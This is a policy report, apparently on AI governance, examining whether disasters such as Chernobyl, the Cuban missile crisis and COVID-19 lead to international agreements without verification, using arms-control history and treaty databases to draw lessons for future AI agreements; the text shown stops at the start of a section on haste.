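# Why disasters lead to treaties without verification, and what that means for AI

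## What verification is and what treaties use in its place

Verification means gathering evidence of what a party does and judging from it whether the party is keeping an agreement. Some agreements between governments provide for extensive verification, but many provide for none and rely instead on notices, reports, meetings or trust. Two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union show how wide the range is.

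The two governments signed the first on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) set up the "hotline", a direct link between the two heads of government for use in emergencies. Each side maintained the link on its own territory, without inspections. Each gave the other four sets of teletype machines free of charge, and their embassies delivered the tapes containing the encryption keys.

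The other agreement is the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles and put foreign inspectors at factory gates. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors could watch the exits of a missile plant at Votkinsk in the Urals around the clock, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors could do the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, but neither group could go inside.

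A lack of verification matters only where a party could gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so it did not make the hotline the weaker agreement. The parties to a hotline have very little to gain by cheating. If one government fails to maintain its terminal, messages go unanswered, the other government finds out, and neither has gained anything. A government that secretly keeps banned missiles does gain something, and its rival may find out too late.

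The hotline grew out of proposals that predated the crisis. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a State Department account, President Kennedy's disarmament programme of September 1961 had already proposed advance notice of military movements, observation posts at air bases and transport centres, and extra inspections. Both governments included better communication between leaders in their draft disarmament treaties in 1962, months before the crisis. In December 1962 the United States proposed a list of measures against accidental war, to be adopted together or one at a time. Within about six months the two sides had agreed on the communications link, which Kennedy (1963) called "a limited but practical step forward". The crisis therefore sped up an existing proposal, and the measure that was agreed quickly was one that needed no checking.

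### Evidence, judgement and enforcement

This report's definition of verification follows *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. A United Nations expert panel (2007) defined the word in much the same way. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023) noted that there is no internationally agreed definition of nuclear disarmament verification. It gave a working definition in which gathering and analysing information serves "to enable assessment of compliance". That phrase doesn't specify who assesses compliance, which may be why experts from 25 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, could all accept it.

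Monitoring is only the collection of evidence. Verification adds a judgement "made at the political level", writes Edward Ifft, a former American arms control negotiator, in *Witness for the Prosecution*. He notes that inspection teams in the field may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This limit makes their visits less confrontational, and it is also needed because a verdict may depend on evidence the team never saw.

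The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) divides verification into five parts. The treaty's language defines what the parties may and may not do. Monitoring systems collect data. Analysts sort the data, compare sources and try to resolve what is unclear. Political leaders then judge whether the parties are complying. If they think a party is not, they decide how to respond, from making a private query to leaving the treaty.

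Enforcement, the penalty or pressure that follows a finding of cheating, belongs to that last step and can fail even when every earlier step has worked. In 1993 the United States showed the Security Council satellite images to support its charge that North Korea was breaking its nuclear obligations. UNIDIR records that the Council did not act on the charge. People often describe such cases as failures of verification, even though evidence was gathered and a judgement reached. This confusion makes verification look less useful than it is.

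### A ladder of oversight

Agreements without verification usually have something else in its place. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sort arms control agreements into four levels: verified compliance, where an independent body has access and can confirm what states say; demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves; consultation, where states can raise concerns; and none of these.

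The scheme is a good start but coarse. It has no separate level for a duty to give notice. Its top level is meant for agreements with an independent body, but it includes some that had none. The SALT agreements relied on each side's own satellites, and the inspectors at Votkinsk worked for the rival government. The ladder below has more levels, and most of its examples come from UNIDIR.

| Rung | What the agreement provides | Example |
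|---|---|---|
| No oversight | A promise and nothing more | The 1925 Geneva Protocol against using chemical and bacteriological weapons, as signed |
| Consultation | Parties can raise a complaint and discuss it | The 1977 treaty against hostile modification of the environment |
| Notification duty | A party tells the others about an event; they have no right to check | The 1975 Helsinki Final Act: 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by 25,000 or more troops |
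| Self-reporting | A party reports regularly on its own conduct | The UN arms register of 1991: yearly figures for weapons imports and exports |
| Peer review | Other governments read the report and question it | The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety: review meetings on national reports |
| Observation from outside | Each party watches the others with its own satellites and sensors | The SALT I agreements of 1972 |
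| Reciprocal inspection | Parties send inspectors to each other's sites | The INF Treaty of 1987 |
| Independent inspection | An international body sends inspectors | The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention |

Verification, as used here, requires at least observation from outside. Under weaker arrangements, what the parties learn about one another through the agreement comes from the party being described. Peer review is harder to classify because it includes a judgement, but the reviewers are judging a report written by the government under review. If the report is thin, they can ask for more but cannot go and look for themselves.

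Measures weaker than verification can still help expose false reports. The arms register has no procedure for checking its figures, but UNIDIR points out that anyone can compare one country's declared exports with another's declared imports. To hide a false entry, a country therefore needs its trading partner to misreport the trade too, or to file no report. By 2003, important states in the Middle East had filed none.

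Agreements also combine weaker and stronger measures, and sometimes add stronger ones later. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 1,700 notifications and 33 inspections between the United States and Russia in the first 11 months of New START, the nuclear arms treaty that came into force in 2011. A notification means more when an inspector can check it. In 1975, European states promised to notify one another of manoeuvres, a measure many critics would have dismissed as worthless. In 1986 they added a right of inspection, though no state had to accept more than three inspections a year.

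### Where the evidence comes from

A government can collect evidence with or without the other side's help. National technical means are the satellites, sensors and intelligence that a state uses without that help. The Congressional Research Service observes that the United States and Russia would run these systems even if no treaty existed, because they want the intelligence. UNIDIR calls the term a euphemism for every source available to a state, and says that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it.

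Cooperative monitoring requires the inspected party's consent. It includes on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility covered by the agreement, as well as sealed sensors and permanent posts like the one at Votkinsk. The inspected party usually attaches conditions to its consent. Under managed access, for example, it may cover equipment or switch off computers unrelated to the treaty, as long as the inspectors can still determine whether it is complying.

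States can use satellites without permission, but satellites show little of what is inside large buildings and nothing inside tunnels, and only a few states own good ones. Ifft asks how a country such as Bolivia could judge technical allegations about Iran. In practice it has to rely on an international inspectorate or take another government's word. Governments with good intelligence are reluctant to share it because this can expose their sources. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States promised UN inspectors incriminating information but failed to supply it, either because it withheld some of what it had or, Ifft adds, because the information did not exist. He concludes that most of the world will now find a respected international body more credible than any single country.

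### Missed violations and false alarms

A verifier can miss a violation or report one that never happened. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, focused on the sites governments had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Ifft recalls Cold War officials and commentators who mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites.

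Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed violations, and vice versa. Suppose an agency checks 1,000 sites, of which 10 are cheating. Its test flags nine of the 10 cheats and 5% of the 990 honest sites, which makes about 59 alarms, about 50 of them false. If the agency demands stronger evidence before raising an alarm, it might flag only 1% of honest sites but catch only six cheats. It would then raise about 16 alarms, about 10 of them false, and miss four cheats instead of one. The right threshold depends on how much harm a hidden violation could do and how much damage a wrong accusation would cause.

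Better instruments can reduce both errors at once, but clear-cut evidence is not always the right goal. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) uses a simple model to argue that a system can give more ambiguous evidence and still do better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. O'Neill was disagreeing with American officials who wanted systems that gave unambiguous answers about Soviet compliance.

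No verification system can prove that there are no violations. Inspectors may find none because they went to the wrong site or arrived in the wrong week. UNIDIR describes the working standard as a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Which violations count as significant is a political judgment, because a state worries more about a missile hidden by an enemy than about the same missile hidden by an ally.

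### Disasters, near misses and discovered cheating

"Disaster" here means actual harm, such as the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in 1986. A near miss is an event in which the feared harm did not happen. The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis, in which an American pilot died when Soviet forces shot down his aircraft, but there was no nuclear war. OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) similarly distinguishes AI incidents and disasters, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which involve potential harm.

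Unlike a disaster, the discovery of cheating may involve no harm. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection, and according to Baker, this led policymakers to strengthen nuclear inspections greatly.

The differences between disasters, near misses and discovered cheating matter for verification, though for most purposes all three can be called "crises". A disaster is evidence that a danger is real, but it is little evidence of whether governments keep their promises. Many disasters are also focusing events, which are sudden, harmful and widely seen events that push an issue onto the political agenda. A near miss may frighten the leaders who lived through it but not the public. Discovered cheating bears directly on verification because it exposes a gap in the existing checks. If strong inspections have mostly followed discovered cheating, a history that groups Iraq with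 Chernobyl will wrongly credit disasters with producing those inspections.

### The claim under test

The claim has four premises:

1. Disasters lead governments to make agreements.
2. The agreements made after disasters usually lack verification.
3. Identifiable causes explain the lack.
4. The same causes apply to AI.

If all four hold, an AI disaster will probably lead to an agreement whose parties cannot check one another, but any of the four could fail. It is easy to overstate how often disasters produce agreements, because treaties leave records and disasters that led to no treaty tend to be forgotten. The hotline followed a near miss, so it is not evidence that disasters produce agreements.

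Weak oversight is common in arms control agreements, whatever prompted them. Wan and colleagues place nearly 40% of 128 agreements in their bottom category. The claim that disasters lead to treaties without verification therefore requires comparing treaties made after disasters with other treaties. If both groups lack verification equally often, disasters don't explain its absence.

The remedy depends on why a treaty lacks verification. If negotiators left out inspection because they were in a hurry, a slower negotiation or a later protocol could add it. If governments refuse inspectors to protect secrets, more time alone will not help, and someone has to find a way to check compliance without exposing those secrets. An agreement like the hotline, which gives the parties nothing worth hiding, does not need verification.

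Applying this to AI requires three terms. Compute means the specialised chips and processing operations that train and run AI models. A training run is the computation that produces a model, usually on thousands of chips over weeks or months. The model weights are the file of learned numbers that make up the trained model. Baker considers rules on large training runs, checked through mechanisms built into the chips. With enough preparation, Baker argues, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparation would include secure ways of inspecting chips without exposing what runs on them, and a first, incomplete inspection system that governments could expand later. This argument applies to chips, which inspectors can count, but weights are harder to track because anyone who holds the file can copy it.

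## Do treaties made after disasters lack verification?

The evidence that disasters lead to agreements that lack verification usually consists of a few well-known cases. The table lists six, with the number of years between the first agreement after each event and the first verification in the same field.

| Event | First agreement afterwards | First verification in the field | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
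| Poison gas in the First World War, from 1915 | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 72 |
| Castle Bravo, 1954: fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | From outside, 1963; on site, 1990 | 0 or 27 |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline, 1963 | By satellite under SALT I, 1972; on site under the INF Treaty, 1988 | 9 or 25 |
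| *Torrey Canyon*, 1967: tanker wreck off Cornwall | Conventions on liability and on intervention at sea, 1969 | Coordinated port inspections in Europe, 1982 | 13 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on early notification and assistance, 1986 | None; peer review under a 1994 convention | 40 so far |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | None | 1 so far |

The lag between a first agreement and its verification depends heavily on what counts as verification. None of the six first agreements put international inspectors on the ground, which supports the claim if verification requires inspectors. The 1963 test ban has no inspections, but each side could detect the other's explosions in the atmosphere with its own instruments, so the lag is zero under the definition used here. If inspectors are required, the lag lasts until 1990, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to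 let each other's teams measure large underground tests.

The later checks also tend to cover a different promise from the earlier one. The satellites used to verify SALT I counted missile launchers and had nothing to do with the hotline, which needed no checking. European port inspectors check a ship's equipment and papers, whereas the 1969 conventions dealt mainly with who pays for a spill and when a coastal state may step in. Even the gas row pairs a ban on using chemical weapons with a later ban on having them. A long lag therefore doesn't always mean that a promise went unchecked throughout.

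### Disasters that led to no treaty

All six events in the table led to an agreement, so they can't show how often disasters lead to one. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, ran a fairer test by looking at crises that were followed by varying degrees of cooperation.

About 140,000 people left their homes after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. Other governments followed the accident closely, but it produced no treaty. Governments adopted two binding conventions within five months of the Chernobyl accident. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding action plan. Governments revised the existing health regulations after the SARS outbreak of 2003 and made no new binding agreement after the Ebola outbreak of 2014.

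COVID-19 led to a new treaty, though slowly. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. They are still negotiating its annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines, and now aim to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Bhopal is the hardest case for the first premise. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in the Indian city leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people, while Chernobyl killed about 30 in its first months. Yet Bhopal produced no global treaty comparable to the Chernobyl conventions. The nearest equivalent is the International Labour Organization's 1993 convention on major industrial accidents, which only a small minority of states have ratified. The death toll evidently didn't decide whether a treaty followed. The Option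 Space puts more weight on whether harm crosses borders, which fits both cases, since Chernobyl's fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany while the gas at Bhopal stayed in India.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reads the record more optimistically. It cites the responses to the Cuban crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as signs that threats on that scale can motivate deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. Seventeen days after the 2001 attacks, the UN Security Council obliged every state to act against the financing of terrorism, but it checked compliance mainly by having each state report on itself. This case supports the premise that disasters lead to agreements, and it doesn't contradict the premise that those agreements lack verification.

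The first premise holds, then, only if "lead to" means "sometimes lead to".

### How often other treaties lack verification

Judging the second premise requires a base rate, the share of all treaties that lack verification. The best available figures come from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which maintains a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817. The centre released the first version in June 2024 and an enlarged one a year later, according to its page *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*.

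The analyses of that database are much hastier than the database itself. They came out of an online research sprint in April 2026, in which more than 20 teams worked for two days, as the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* page records. One of those teams was Wan and colleagues, whose figure of nearly 40% without any oversight covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. (Their heading says 40% of all regulated weapons, but they counted agreements.)

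That figure understates how rare verification is, because it leaves out agreements that provide only for consultation or self-reporting. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, counted 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties, while Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, counted the same 99 in 31 agreements. On either count, only about a quarter of the 128 agreements have any verification.

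This base rate makes the table of six cases much weaker evidence. If six agreements were drawn at random from the Uppsala database, there would be about a one-in-six chance that all of them lacked verification. The six cases also weren't chosen at random, because people remember them partly for fitting the pattern.

An older study seems at first to contradict this. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010) examined a random sample of 235 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty collection. It found that 134 had some system for monitoring compliance, including eight of the nine disarmament agreements. *Monitoring provisions* (Koremenos, 2016) gives nearly the same shares, 60% overall and 89% for disarmament.

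Nine agreements are too few to compare with 128, but the larger difference is in what counts as monitoring. Koremenos and Raustiala include self-reporting, which was the most common way of collecting data in their sample. Their percentages imply that only about 25 of the 235 agreements provided for on-site inspection: 15 of 47 on security, seven of 43 on the environment, three of 42 on human rights and none of 103 on economics. So governments often agree to some kind of reporting but seldom to inspection.

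### Scoring the agreements that have some checks

A yes-or-no count treats a treaty with one weak check like a treaty with a dozen strong ones. Another sprint team, Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to measure the difference by giving 31 agreements a score from 0 to 100. It combines six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2.0)
- how deep the inspectors' access goes (2.0)
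- whether inspections start automatically or the host can delay or refuse them (1.5)
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5)
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- provisions on national technical means.

The team gave the last two less weight because it regards them as institutional background, but it did not state how much less. Users can adjust the weights in an online tool and see how the ranking changes.

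START I, the American–Soviet treaty of 1991 on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.7. The INF Treaty scored 53.7. Open Skies, a 1992 treaty that let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, scored 36.5, and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with large exceptions. Biological weapons are among the most dangerous, yet their treaty scored near the bottom. Open Skies, which covers no particular weapon, scored above the average for the high-risk group.

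The score is too crude for a gap of a point or two to mean anything. It puts the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection procedure, slightly above the Antarctic Treaty, which scored 17.4 and lets its main parties inspect any station on the continent at any time. The score probably reflects the variety of provisions in a text more than anyone's ability to detect cheating. But the gap between START I and the Biological Weapons Convention is wide enough that it would remain under most changes to the weights.

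The team's explanation for the exceptions is political and does not involve disasters. The treaties with the highest scores were mostly between the United States and either the Soviet Union or Russia, where each side had the same reason to demand checks and the same ability to carry them out. Treaties with many parties had weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons.

### The comparison that would settle it

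To find out whether disasters make verification less likely, someone would have to sort agreements both by whether a disaster prompted them and by whether they provided for verification from the start. None of the Uppsala analyses does this, and neither do Koremenos and Raustiala. The grid below gives examples, not counts, so it shows only that each combination has occurred. Its top row includes wars and near misses because defenders of the claim usually count them as disasters.

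| | Verification from the start | No verification in the text |
|---|---|---|
| **After a disaster, war or near miss** | Versailles, 1919; Security Council Resolution 687, 1991; Treaty of Tlatelolco, 1967 | Geneva Protocol, 1925; Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963; the Chernobyl conventions, 1986 |
| **No single disaster** | Antarctic Treaty, 1959; START I, 1991 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |

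The claim depends on the proportion of agreements in each row that lack verification. Suppose 24 of the 128 Uppsala agreements followed a disaster. At the overall rate, about 18 of those 24 would lack verification, so finding 18 would not support the claim. Finding 23 would support it, since chance alone would produce 23 or more less than 1% of the time.

Even then, post-disaster treaties might lack verification because they are multilateral rather than because they followed a disaster. Fallout, oil and viruses affect many countries, so the agreements that follow them tend to have many parties. Chennery and colleagues found 61 of the 99 verification mechanisms in the database in bilateral agreements.

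The decade in which a treaty is made also affects whether it includes verification. Wan and colleagues found 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, more than half of all such agreements in the database, and none in the 2000s. A treaty made after a disaster in 2005 would probably have lacked verification for reasons unrelated to the disaster.

Whether a treaty includes monitoring may also depend on how easily the parties can see what each other is doing. Koremenos and Raustiala estimate that the chance of monitoring rises from 44% to 92% when they can't, or from 47% to 85% when the parties also face other obstacles such as an incentive to cheat. They call these results very preliminary, and their measure of monitoring again includes self-reporting. If the finding holds, a fair comparison would have to match post-disaster treaties with others in which cheating was equally hard to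 see.

The grid also leaves out cases where states reached no agreement. Arms control "is the exception rather than the rule" (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*), and states usually compete without it. An unverified treaty signed after a disaster may have added a weak agreement where there would otherwise have been none, or it may have done harm by displacing a stronger treaty that states would have signed a few years later. Counting treaties can't show which happened.

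### The cases that don't fit

The Treaty of Versailles is the strongest evidence against the view that disasters lead to treaties with weak verification. The victors of the First World War limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, forbade it to make or import poison gas, and sent inspectors to check that it complied. Under the articles reprinted in the US State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, the Allied military commission took delivery of German weapons, chose where they would be handed over, and supervised their destruction. Germany had to supply any document the commission thought necessary and pay for the commission's upkeep.

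TIME's *Momentous Transition* reported, as the Allied commission was leaving Germany, that some 200 of its officers had toured the country for seven years, each with a car and a German chauffeur. They visited garrisons, forts, ships and dye factories, among other sites. The Allies withdrew the commission in January 1927.

If the 1919 ban on German gas counts as the first agreement, the first row of the lag table changes for Germany, where inspection followed within about a year. The 72-year lag still applies to everyone else. The victors imposed inspection on Germany, but in 1925 they signed a gas ban of their own that didn't include it.

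Access on this scale still didn't produce reliable evidence. TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought* reports that German officials said flamethrowers were for killing insects and range finders were for measuring the height of clouds. It also cites a 1944 study that concluded that only a complete and prolonged occupation could have overcome the government's concealment.

The Security Council did something similar to Iraq in April 1991, after a coalition drove its army out of Kuwait. Under Resolution 687, Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and inspectors could visit sites they chose as well as those Iraq declared. The IAEA handled the nuclear side.

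Both cases refute the simplest form of the claim, since wars are disasters and strict inspection followed at once. But in each case the inspected country had lost the war and couldn't refuse, and neither the Allies in 1919 nor the coalition in 1991 opened their own arsenals in return. It seems reasonable to treat imposed disarmament separately from agreements among governments that are free to refuse, though doing so narrows the claim.

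The narrower claim also has an exception. After the Cuban missile crisis, Latin American governments negotiated the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region. They signed it in February 1967, little more than four years after the crisis. According to the IAEA, it was the first treaty of its kind to require all its parties to accept international safeguards on all their nuclear activity. These countries agreed to the safeguards without having been defeated.

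The idea of a nuclear-free zone predated the crisis, however. NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty* dates the first regional proposal to 1958, and Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)* recounts that Brazil suggested such a zone at the United Nations in mid-1962, a few months before the crisis. As with the hotline, the crisis advanced an effort that had already begun. It also helped that the countries accepting inspectors had no nuclear weapons to hide. Cuba, where the crisis had taken place, was the last country in the region to ratify, in October 2002.

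The Antarctic Treaty shows that governments can accept inspection without a disaster. Twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it in 1959 and agreed to keep the continent free of military activity. Observers from the main parties may enter any station at any time and inspect ships and aircraft unloading there. The two superpowers were then refusing to allow each other similar inspections at home, but Antarctica held no missile bases or weapons factories, so they gave up very little by opening it.

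No single disaster prompted the Biological Weapons Convention, though it often appears in lists of treaties that followed a crisis and lacked verification. Negotiations advanced after President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Parties can consult one another about suspected violations, but the treaty has no formal process for inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while party to the convention, until defectors exposed the work. The convention counts slightly against the claim that disasters lead to treaties without verification, because its negotiators left out verification without the pressure of an emergency.

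### A version of the claim that holds up

Disasters and near misses sometimes lead governments to make an agreement, often one already proposed. When every party can refuse inspectors, that first agreement usually doesn't provide for them. Inspection may come years later, often in a treaty about something else, or not at all. Most agreements not prompted by a disaster also lack inspection, and nobody has yet shown that a disaster makes it less likely.

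## Why governments agree quickly after a disaster and leave inspection out

A disaster makes a neglected problem urgent for a short time. Three American scholars have explained how this happens, though all three wrote about US domestic politics, not treaties.

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first only experts worry about a problem. Then some event alarms the public, which expects a quick solution. As people gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay, they lose interest, and the issue then gets only occasional attention. Downs added that organisations founded during the alarm usually outlive it.

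John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines what governments adopt while a problem has their attention. Kingdon, a political scientist, interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington and found that specialists develop proposals for years, whether or not anyone has asked for them. When a problem becomes pressing or the political mood changes, a "policy window" opens and advocates put forward a proposal they already have. The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable and in line with the values of the people who must approve them. The window can close when politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

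In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland tested the effect of focusing events by comparing how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did. Birkland argued that this was because seismologists and engineers were organised and had proposals ready, while no comparable group was pushing for hurricane measures.

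### What fits through a short window

An inspection system takes much longer to prepare than a duty to report. Negotiators have to settle which sites inspectors may enter, how much notice they must give, what they may measure, what the host may cover up, and who pays. A duty to report needs a definition of the event and a contact point staffed day and night. If attention lasts a year and the inspection rules would take three years to write, governments adopt the duty to report without them.

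Treaty conferences also tend to work by consensus, so a provision has to be acceptable to nearly everyone. Suppose 60 governments are negotiating, and each has a 1% chance of refusing a notification duty and a 10% chance of refusing inspection. If they decide independently, the chance that none refuses is about 55% for the notification duty but only about 0.2% for inspection. With two governments, the chance for inspection is 81%. Real governments bargain and follow their allies, so these numbers exaggerate the effect, but the effect would help explain why the Uppsala researchers found most verification mechanisms in bilateral agreements.

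More time would solve the problem of drafting inspection rules, but it wouldn't necessarily persuade a government that objects to inspectors. This difference makes it possible to test whether haste is the cause.

### Chernobyl, April to September 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon but told no other government. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff determined that the contamination came from elsewhere, and Swedish diplomats asked Moscow about it. That evening, almost three days after the explosion, Soviet television announced the accident in a short statement.

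On 5 May the leaders of seven large Western economies, meeting in Tokyo, called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. On 14 May Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed an international system of prompt warning. Within three weeks of the accident, both sides of the Cold War had asked for much the same thing.

The IAEA already had much of the text. After the Three Mile Island accident, experts it brought together wrote non-binding guidelines on emergency assistance, published in 1984, and on reporting accidents and exchanging information, published in 1985. Government experts met in Vienna on 21 July 1986 and by 15 August had turned the guidelines into two draft conventions. The agency's General Conference held a special session on 24–26 September to adopt them, according to the circular that reproduces the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*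 (1986).

The assistance convention sets up a procedure for asking for help. A government that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may decline. The government that asked keeps overall control of the work on its own territory.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) is stricter. If an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety, the state responsible must "forthwith" notify the countries at risk and the IAEA of the accident's time, place and nature. It must then promptly supply details such as the cause, the make-up and height of the release, and the weather, and keep this information up to date.

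The state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether a release is serious enough to report. It need only pass on the data it has at the time and answer follow-up questions "as far as is reasonably practicable". For accidents outside the convention's scope, such as those involving nuclear weapons, notice is optional. Neither convention lets foreign experts enter a plant to find out whether there has been an accident, whether the reported figures are right, or whether the reactor was safe to begin with.

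Under the notification convention, a party with no nuclear activities of its own can ask the IAEA to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system if it borders a nuclear state that has not joined. Among states that have joined, the drafters relied on accident reports from the states themselves.

### From peer review to the Vienna Declaration

The 1986 conventions cover what governments do after an accident. Governments didn't adopt a binding treaty on preventing accidents until June 1994, when they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Much of the pressure for it came from Western European governments worried about Soviet-designed reactors in Eastern Europe.

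The 1994 convention applies to civilian nuclear power plants on land. Its parties must license their plants, assess their safety, prepare for emergencies, and keep the regulator effectively separate from anyone promoting nuclear energy. These are general duties rather than detailed technical standards. The parties meet in Vienna at least every three years to review one another's national reports, and their discussions are confidential. The IAEA sends teams to review safety inside plants only when a government invites them.

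Japan had been through four rounds of this peer review by March 2011, when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Its nuclear regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Anyone reading Japan's reports could have known that, so in this case the lack of pressure to change mattered more than any lack of information.

The Fukushima accident gave governments another chance to agree on inspection. In June 2011 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, proposed random safety reviews of about one in ten of the world's nuclear plants over three years, which would have been fairly close to inspection. The action plan that governments approved in September instead encouraged them to invite reviews voluntarily.

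Switzerland then proposed amending the 1994 convention to require that new plants meet stronger design objectives for preventing large radioactive releases, and that the same objectives guide upgrades to old plants. The parties voted in 2014 to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference. The United States opposed the amendment, arguing among other things that ratification would take years and leave countries under different rules. In February 2015 the conference adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles but is not binding. The dispute was about design standards and the cost of upgrades. Peer review would have remained the only check even if the amendment had passed.

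### The Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 raised the question of inspection much more directly. In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which had reviewed the world's handling of the pandemic, recommended that WHO have "guaranteed rights of access" to investigate outbreaks. An Associated Press report carried by Medical Xpress (2021) called this contentious because governments would have to give up some of their powers. *Pandemic treaty as an instrument to strengthen global health security* (2024) similarly argued that the treaty should address gaps in independent verification and inspection under the International Health Regulations, the existing binding rules on reporting outbreaks.

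Governments amended those regulations in June 2024 but left out the power to investigate an outbreak site without restrictions, as Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* reported. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO adopted in May 2025, doesn't provide it either. Each party must strengthen its plans for preventing and detecting outbreaks, as far as its resources allow, and monitor its own preparedness. It must also report periodically on what it has done. A new mechanism will consider the reports and make non-binding recommendations, and it must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive".

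Negotiators removed even the word "compliance" from the pandemic treaty, according to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (Deol, Hannon and colleagues, 2025). The existing tools for judging preparedness are weak. Countries fill in an annual self-assessment, which critics consider easy to manipulate, and external evaluations are voluntary. *No Time to Gamble* (Clark and Sirleaf, 2024) concluded that these tools leave large uncertainties about which countries are ready.

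The objections were mainly about sovereignty. Think Global Health reports that all 49 Republican senators asked President Biden to withdraw support for the agreement and the amended regulations, calling them "intolerable infringements upon U.S. sovereignty". American opposition can't be the whole explanation, since the United States had left the talks months before they ended. Slovakia forced a vote at the last stage, and its prime minister said the agreement violated sovereignty. The *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) records 124 votes in favour, none against and 11 abstentions. The agreement drew these objections even though its text explicitly denies WHO any authority over national law or policy. A right to enter laboratories would presumably have met far more resistance.

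The agreement is still not open for signature because governments must first adopt its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The annex would set the terms on which countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines, medicines and other benefits in return. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production of relevant products available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Sixty governments must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

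By July 2026, negotiators were considering two designs for the annex, according to Buder (2026) in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. The African countries want a "federated" model and the European Union a "hybrid" one. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and binding contracts, but they differ on where samples and data would be held and when a company would start to owe something for using them. Under the African model, samples and data stay with the country or region, and a manufacturer must sign agreements before getting access.

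The eighth round of talks, in September, ended without consensus. At the start of the ninth, in November, Pakistan's representative argued that countries will share pathogens quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That round didn't finish the annex either.

The same governments that refused inspection of outbreaks are arguing over how to trace samples. A company could profit by using a pathogen sequence without paying for it, and countries that supply sequences want to be able to detect this. Negotiators do ask for evidence when there is an obvious gain from cheating, even in an agreement that grew out of a disaster.

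### Is haste the reason?

If haste kept inspection out of these agreements, the slower negotiations should have included more of it.

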